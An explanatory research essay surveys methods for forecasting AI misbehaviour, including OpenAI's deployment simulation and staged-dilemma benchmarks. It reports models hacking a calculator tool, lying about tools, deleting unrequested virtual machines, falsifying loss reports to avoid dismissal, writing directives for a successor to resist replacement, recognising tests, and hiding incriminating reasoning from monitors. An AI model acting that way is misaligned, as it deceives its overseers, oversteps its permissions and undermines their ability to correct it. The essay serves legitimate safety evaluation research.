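More recently, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) obtained a much stronger result for simpler networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied basic networks whose connections have random strengths, as they do before training. Their method estimates a network's average output without running it. It tracks the averages and joint variation of the activity in each layer, along with further quantities, called cumulants, that describe how far the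 activity departs from a bell curve.

They tested it on the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold. With N random samples, the typical error of an ordinary estimate, relative to the true probability p, is about

1/√(pN)

Once p falls below 1/N, the error from sampling is larger than 100%, so guessing zero would be more accurate. The new method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about one in 570,000, its error was below 30%, while the error from sampling would be about 1,000%. The new method outperformed all the alternatives tested until the probability was almost 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

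Wu and colleagues conjecture that an estimate based on a network's workings can always match one based on sampling, provided the estimator also has a record of how training shaped the network. The talk *Low probability estimation* calls this the matching sampling principle. If it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play each other.

The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to train models on such estimates. A dangerous event that never comes up in the data has no effect on ordinary training, but its calculated probability could still be used to train the model. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) describes a plan to watch for structure as it forms during training, use it to improve the estimate of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. In a first trial, Wu and colleagues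 trained a small network to imitate another using only calculated estimates. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The main obstacle is that the method relies on the connections being random. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make complicated departures from the bell curve important, and the current method doesn't track them. These departures already cause difficulty in very small networks. According to the center's *AlgZoo*, even matching random sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

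## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour before release

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method, called deployment simulation, that uses past chatbot conversations to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. A company that already runs a chatbot has records of millions of situations, and the next version will face many similar ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had new models continue real conversations, counted the bad replies, and compared the counts with what the models did after release.

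OpenAI's work is the strongest practical case for measuring averages. It forecasts prevalence, the share of real uses in which a given behaviour occurs, and this requires no theory of the model's goals. An observer can count how often a language model lies about using a tool without knowing which goal it has, or whether it has one.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave while people are still using GPT-5.2. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list. The researchers then settle on a set of grading instructions for each kind, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses them to grade the new replies. The share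 of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader scores a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background.

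The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, so GPT-5.4 was the stricter test. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. They later found two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and the simulation compared less well with those methods after the corrections.

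### Hits and misses

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) mostly describes errors as ratios, and reports a median error across the releases of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by that factor.

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a crude forecast could achieve a high correlation, because some behaviours are always hundreds of times as common as others.

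Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is harder. OpenAI's usual test for harmful content uses difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply in the test, so the test could not predict a change either way. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times.

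Difficult prompts can mislead because they over-represent the situations in which older models failed. On difficult prompts about violent crime, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies 4.1% of the time, up from 1.8% for GPT-5. But in real use, the rate of such replies fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

The figure of 12 out of 13 does not measure how reliable a typical forecast is, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

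| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

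The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. In their registered test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of flagged replies. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly worse average (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). A few common behaviours largely determine this average. Leaving out fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead, and leaving out lying about tools would put it much further behind.

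The simulation was more useful in categories where rates changed more. By the ratio measure, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. A forecast that assumes no change is often accurate, but it can't predict that a new model will behave worse.

GPT-5.1 was the first model to engage in calculator hacking, using its browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. Someone predicting GPT-5.1's behaviour from the goal of helping its users would have had little reason to expect this. The researchers' audit found the behaviour when they later ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, so OpenAI could have known beforehand. But the method's worst failure also involved calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that the behaviour would nearly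 disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

### Changed conversations or an unrealistic environment

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model. It can also fail because the simulation differs from the real product, for example in how the model's tools respond. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations after release. Let r(5.4) be its real rate of some behaviour, and let r(5.4→5.2) and r(5.4→5.4) be its simulated rates when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. Then

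r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ]

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right compares the same model in the same conversations, so it measures the effect of the simulated environment. The second compares the same model in the same environment and changes only the conversations. The two factors can cancel. For example, if the environment doubles a rate and the older conversations halve it, the forecast is right by luck.

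The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the real product, and they say they have since fixed this.

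Changes in the conversations had encouragingly little effect. No tracked behaviour shifted nearly as much as policy C's bad state in the first section, which became 1,000 times as common. But these were successive models in one series, released within months of each other. Rates also varied over time within a single release, often by more than they changed between releases, so Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations might further reduce the error from changed conversations.

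Coding agents need a more elaborate simulation. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files may have changed by the time of the test. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A judge model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to identify the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from random guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

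### When a model recognises a test

Forecasts can also be wrong because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. A request that looks like a test is a different state from a real request, even if the task is the same. If every test is recognisable, the average over the tests includes only states that rarely occur in real use.

Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with standard tests of alignment and ability. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation was a test. Monitors checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment, and whether it mentioned grading or oversight more generally.

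| Share of conversations | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The judge relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations rarely contain them, and those that do often come from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

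These results don't show that a new model will be equally unlikely to suspect a test. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, but in a real forecast the earlier replies come from an older model and might seem out of character to the new one. A model could also recognise a test without saying so.

### A check with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. Three newer models each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent records. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave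 more, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also reports that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the old conversations at about its real rate. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, as an outside auditor would usually have to do, made the forecasts of misalignment only slightly worse on average. But the forecasts were much less accurate for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times those for the other categories. A few very low rates probably inflate that figure, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat contains few long tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

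In another experiment, they gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that runs conversations designed to provoke high-stakes misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri results ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these 11 models in the same order.

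This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how models will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as made-up facts and excessive compliance may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. They don't know which explanation is right. If the cautious one is, the agreement is between two averages and reveals little about rare, dangerous behaviour.

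### Rare and unprecedented situations

Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of 2.86 or more per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in ChatGPT. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were at most ten new kinds this common, the chance of missing one or more of them was at most 5%.

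The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The main evidence that it would detect one is that it found calculator hacking, but that behaviour was relatively common in GPT-5.1. A behaviour just below the threshold could also still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

For kinds of misbehaviour already on the list, the limit is lower. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It could easily measure the failures of Policy C, which fails once in 10,000 decisions, since a random sample of 200,000 would contain about 20 failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations, as in the importance sampling described in the previous section.

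The records also leave out a lot of use. The ChatGPT forecasts exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, coding sessions in its Codex tool, software that connects to the models directly, and people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Some of these uses may be riskier than average. For instance, people may choose a temporary chat because a request is sensitive.

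Another limit is that the simulation replaces only one reply. The regret formula in the first section weights each state by how often the agent's own behaviour leads to it. In the simulation, the weights depend on how often an older model and its users reached each state. A new model that is more persistent, or that users trust with longer tasks, may reach situations its predecessor never did. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but the researchers could check this only for behaviours common enough to measure.

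A situation that no past user has created gets zero weight, however many conversations the researchers replay. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even deliberately sampling risky conversations may not reveal a new danger created by a new tool or ability. The forecasts that matter most for AI safety have the same problem. Ordinary users can't shut ChatGPT down or retrain it, so their conversations offer little direct evidence of how a model would respond to operators who tried. Researchers have to stage such situations, as the next section describes.

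Prevalence also doesn't measure how much harm each case does. Two models could help with violent crime equally often, but one model's help could be much more dangerous. For these reasons, OpenAI still uses difficult prompts and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, for rare but severe risks.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in some of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, described the method as experimental and warned that some estimates were significantly biased. By July, the company was confident enough in the method to base three sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on it. The sections cover harmful content in ChatGPT, misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, and misaligned behaviour by coding agents inside the company. In them, OpenAI compares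 simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, and GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both should largely cancel. It forecast about the same amount of harmful content overall, with a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the simulated rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This comparison measures only the error from the environment, because the conversations were the same. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

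The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. An earlier version of the method underestimated this behaviour by a factor of 21, so how reassuring the result is depends on how faithfully the new version reproduces the browser tool.

For coding agents, OpenAI adds a severity scale from 0 to 4, which partly answers the objection that prevalence doesn't measure harm. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission. Using the simulation, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and it saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. In one case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. Severe misbehaviour can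 therefore be common enough to detect with a forecast based on averages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, zero cases in 54,218 tasks rule out only rates above about 5.5 per 100,000, even if the monitor catches every case.

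GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so openly expressed suspicion doesn't explain the improvement.

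Unexpressed suspicion might explain part of the fall in flags. OpenAI's monitor judges misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. Some of the fall could therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. A monitor that relied on the same kind of reasoning after release could miss the same cases, making the forecast appear correct.

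## Language-model agents in staged high-stakes dilemmas

Researchers stage conflicts between an agent and its operators in simulated workplaces. The agent has access to email, company records and other tools. While doing a routine job, it discovers a threat to itself and a way to avert the threat by harming someone else.

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 35 of these dilemmas. In one of them, ARGUS, an agent that checks insurance claims for fraud, learns that a senior adjuster wants to shut it down because it raises too many false alarms. The adjuster's own expense claims are in its queue. ARGUS can judge them on their merits or delay payment by calling them suspicious without good evidence.

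The benchmark combines seven industries with five kinds of threat: a shutdown, a conflict with the agent's original goal, and limits on its reasoning ability, tools or resources. These threats come from the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with almost any final goal have reasons to stay in operation, keep that goal and gain better reasoning, tools and resources. Each scenario also contains an opportunity, such as a manager's private appointments or an approval process that nobody checks. The agent comes across the threat and the opportunity while doing two or three easy tasks, and nobody tells it to hurry or to protect itself. After finishing, it receives a message that its task queue is closed and gets one more chance to act.

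Zhang and colleagues ran each of ten models 25 times in every scenario, for a total of 875 runs per model. They then repeated the test without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 0.3% |
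| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 20.2% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

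The 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is two runs out of 875, so the true rate on this mix of scenarios could be as high as about 0.7%. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged the runs. Its labels agreed substantially with a human expert's on 105 transcripts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but it often mislabeled neutral phrases as malicious, and such errors affect the lowest rates most.

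Staged threats can reveal failures that a test of ordinary work would miss. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models report a company's results to its board, and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. Each model did the job five times. All 40 reports on the profitable years were accurate, but the models faked 7 of the 20 reports on the first loss-making year, 10 of 20 on the second and 14 of 20 on the third. By the 3/n rule, the 40 accurate reports would have seemed to rule out a failure rate above about 7.5%.

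### What one average hides

AM-Bench's averages weight all 35 scenarios equally, although the rates in individual scenarios range from 0% to 100%. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly risk can be spread, using a much larger test of 21 agents in 1,396 scenarios written by language models. The scenarios contain no harmful instructions and always leave the agent a safe way to act. In one example, doctors at an overwhelmed hospital are waiting for an agent to summarize patient records, and the agent could work faster by sending the records to an outside service.

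On average, the agents took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios. The worst 10% of scenarios produced about 37% of all risky actions, and the worst 20% produced about 63%. No agent took the risky action in 577 scenarios (41.3%).

| Scenarios, from worst to safest | Share of scenarios | Share of risky actions | Rate within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 10% | 37% | 77% |
| Second-worst tenth | 10% | 26% | 54% |
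| The rest with any risky action | 39% | 37% | 20% |
| No risky action by any agent | 41% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who used 20.9% as the forecast for every scenario would be too low by a factor of nearly four in the worst tenth.

Chance explains some of this concentration, because ranking scenarios by their results puts unlucky ones at the top. But if every scenario had carried the same 20.9% risk and the agents had erred independently, the worst tenth would have produced only about 18% of the risky actions, and about ten scenarios would have produced none, compared with the actual 577. The scenarios therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and different agents tend to fail in the same ones.

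These figures pool all the agents, with one result per agent in each scenario, so a rate of 77% could mean that about three-quarters of the agents take the risky action every time, or that every agent takes it about three-quarters of the time. In the first case, one observation of an agent would be enough to predict what it will do if it faces that scenario again.

An agent's average failure rate can also stay nearly the same while the scenarios in which it fails change. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour, its rate of risky actions across 400 scenarios fell from 20% to 17%. The instruction seemed to prevent the risky action in about 8% of scenarios but introduce it in another 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the instruction caused the new failures. Some may be due to chance, since an agent can act differently on a second try even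 with the same prompt.

### Does a goal predict the failures?

A forecaster can use the instrumental convergence thesis to make goal-based predictions without knowing the agent's final goal. If a threat to the agent's goal were the main reason for its misbehaviour, removing the threat should prevent most of it. In AM-Bench, removing the threat reduced the average misbehaviour rate across the ten models only from 24.3% to 17.2%, while removing the opportunity reduced it to 8.0%. The threat mattered a lot for some models, nearly doubling Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate. But GPT-5.4 mini and nano misbehaved slightly more without the threat, which Zhang and colleagues are reluctant to dismiss as noise.

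The thesis also doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved so differently under the same threats. Its defenders could reply that an agent may have other goals, such as honesty, that outweigh its interest in survival. A forecaster would then need to know those goals and how strong they are.

In Chen and colleagues' study, agents took the risky action in 26.0% of scenarios that offered a shortcut and 15.8% of those about resisting shutdown, the lowest rate for any of the five motives tested. They disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios designed to elicit disclosure, but used blackmail or similar coercion in only 0.3% of those designed to elicit coercion. In 16 of the 20 transcripts of risky actions that Chen and colleagues read, the agent recognised the competing values but put something like speed or convenience ahead of safety.

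Even a detailed transcript can be consistent with several goals. In one AM-Bench scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a software agent that another system was about to replace. It wrote its own directives into storage that its successor would load at startup, and explained that this would maintain the quality of engineering work. An agent might do this to preserve its own goals or because it took its assigned job too far. In another scenario, Grok 4.20 assigned three bugs through an interface that its employer was phasing out. The judge called this subverting control. Grok said it did this because the old interface was faster and a company record seemed to approve it, so convenience or a misreading would explain the action equally well.

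Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each agent's written reasoning showed awareness of the threat, awareness of the opportunity, recognition that using it would be wrong, and a reason for its decision. For five of the ten models, most misbehaving runs met only some of these conditions. The researchers conclude that models can misbehave without being fully aware of the situation. But an agent that noticed both the threat and the opportunity and explained its plan, but never mentioned that the plan was wrong, would also meet only three of the four conditions. An agent competently pursuing a bad goal might reason this way, so the result is weak evidence against such a goal.

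### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A goal should at least make an agent's errors somewhat repeatable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving a model the same question, usually at least 30 times, and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

For a numerical outcome x with target y, and with x̄ as the average outcome over repeated tries, this is

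E[(x − y)²] = (x̄ − y)² + E[(x − x̄)²]

A model has high bias if it keeps reaching the same wrong outcome and high variance if its outcomes differ between tries. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and variance with something more like an industrial accident. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is perfectly repeatable and 1 if the errors have no consistent part.

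The simplest case is a task that the model either fails (1) or completes (0). If it fails with probability r, its error is r, its bias² is r² and its variance is r(1 − r), so the variance share is 1 − r. This share can distinguish two agents with the same average failure rate. Suppose one agent always fails in a single state that comes up in one decision in 10,000, while another has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in every state. The variance share is 0 for the first agent and 0.9999 for the second. Testers can see the difference only if they include the bad state and test it more than once.

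The same formula applies to AM-Bench if misbehaviour counts as 1 and compliance as 0. The variance share can't exceed 1 minus the average failure rate, however the failures are spread across scenarios, so it is at most 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which misbehaved only twice, it is at least 92%. By this measure, Gemini, which misbehaved most often, was also much more consistent in its errors than Claude.

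In mid-2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split based on the probabilities the model gave each answer. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently on nearly every try.

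In all the tasks, the variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than median reasoning had a higher variance share than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. Allowing models to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, and for most models it slightly reduced the share. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't average actions it can't undo.

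Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for minimizing a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

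Repeated tries matter even for models that rarely fail. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try. If each try has an independent 3% chance of error, the model will answer only about 86% of the questions correctly five times in a row. If the errors always fall on the same 3% of questions, it will answer the other 97% correctly every time.

Random errors are the easier kind to forecast from averages. If a model fails 3% of the time in every state, any large test will reveal that rate, and it will stay the same when conditions change. Repeatable errors in rare states can be missing from the test and then dominate in use, as with policy C.

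### Does inconsistency count against a hidden goal?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to this conclusion, partly because the paper measures incoherence as a ratio. A highly capable system with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as very incoherent, but could still pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that such a system would still be safer, because any goal it wasn't trained to pursue would probably differ between copies and over time.

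RobertM also objects that a model can keep making the same mistake because it lacks an ability. KataGo, for example, was trying to win, but it lost 97% of its games against the ring attack, so almost all of its error in those games was bias. An agent can also act inconsistently while pursuing a goal. One determined to avoid shutdown might threaten a manager in one run and alter a calendar in the next. How much of its error counted as bias would then depend on whether researchers scored the action or the outcome.

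RobertM also argues that the paper largely assumes away deceptive schemers, which behave well until they can safely pursue a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would appear as bias because it consistently achieves an outcome that nobody intended. This is true only in states where the schemer acts on its goal. If it behaves well in every test, its scheming adds no error to the results, and the split between bias and variance describes only its unintentional mistakes.

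The effect of reasoning length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. The variation would then come from the questions, and comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question wouldn't rule this out.

After the criticism, one author agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and the variance share as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding. They also acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

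The split therefore measures how repeatable an agent's behaviour is within one state. Predicting an agent from its goal requires a pattern across different states, which goal-directedness scores are meant to measure. An agent that always misbehaves in one scenario and never in a similar one is perfectly consistent by Hägele and colleagues' measure, but there may be no simple goal that predicts both results.

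### From a staged rate to a forecast

Staged tests measure how often an agent misbehaves in a situation that the researchers have created. To forecast misbehaviour in real use, someone also has to know how often the situation arises:

expected rate = Σ f(s) · r(s)

Here r(s) is the agent's rate of misbehaviour in scenario s, and f(s) is the share of real working sessions in which that scenario occurs. AM-Bench estimates r(s) but not f(s). Zhang and colleagues set their scenarios in industries where people already use AI heavily, but they didn't measure how often an agent in those industries learns of a threat and has the means to avert it. In Chen and colleagues' test, language models wrote 2,500 scenarios and an automated filter kept 1,396, so the mix of scenarios depends on what the models wrote and what the filter kept.

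The table multiplies three of AM-Bench's average rates by invented frequencies to show how much the missing frequency matters. Each figure is the expected number of incidents per million sessions.

| How often such a dilemma arises | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session in 1,000 | 621 | 42 | 2 |
| One session in 100,000 | 6.2 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| One session in 10 million | 0.062 | 0.0042 | 0.0002 |

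Any error in the estimated frequency of dilemmas changes the forecast by the same factor. Comparisons between models are safer because a frequency common to all of them cancels out, but this works only if real dilemmas resemble the benchmark's mix. The forecast also depends on how often each kind of dilemma occurs, because risk is concentrated in certain scenarios. If real dilemmas were all like the worst tenth of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, the average agent would misbehave in 77% of them. If they were all like the safest 41%, it might almost never misbehave.

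Companies could estimate the frequencies from their agents' records by searching for messages about replacement or lost access and checking whether the agent had the means to interfere. They would not have to wait for an agent to misbehave. If n sessions contained no such case, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on how often such cases occur. The bound would hold only while the agents kept the same jobs and permissions, because an agent with access to more email and more systems will encounter more threats and opportunities.

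The other factor, r(s), is also uncertain because it depends on how researchers stage the dilemma. GPT-4.1 preferred the risky action in 13.5% of Chen and colleagues' scenarios when it chose between two descriptions, but took it in 20% when it could act with tools. Lu and colleagues asked models for both a public decision and a hidden one that would guide their real actions. GPT-5-Chat chose the risky option in 0.9% of its public decisions and 92.7% of its hidden ones. The hidden decisions might show what the model would do, or the model might have been playing a role the prompt suggested. Agents may also recognise a staged test, even though AM-Bench's instructions describe at least one of its workplaces as live.

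Zhang and colleagues themselves consider earlier staged tests of this kind contrived. This criticism is strongest when someone presents a staged rate as the prevalence of misbehaviour in ordinary use. It is weaker when people want to predict what an agent will do in a particular situation they know is coming. For example, operators who have decided to shut an agent down need to know how likely it is to misbehave in that shutdown, given the access it has there, not how often shutdowns happen.

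For that purpose, operators would learn more from running a close copy of their own system many times than from a benchmark's average. AM-Bench uses 25 runs per scenario. If none of those runs showed misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without misbehaviour. Even then, the result would apply only to the version of the shutdown that the operators had staged.
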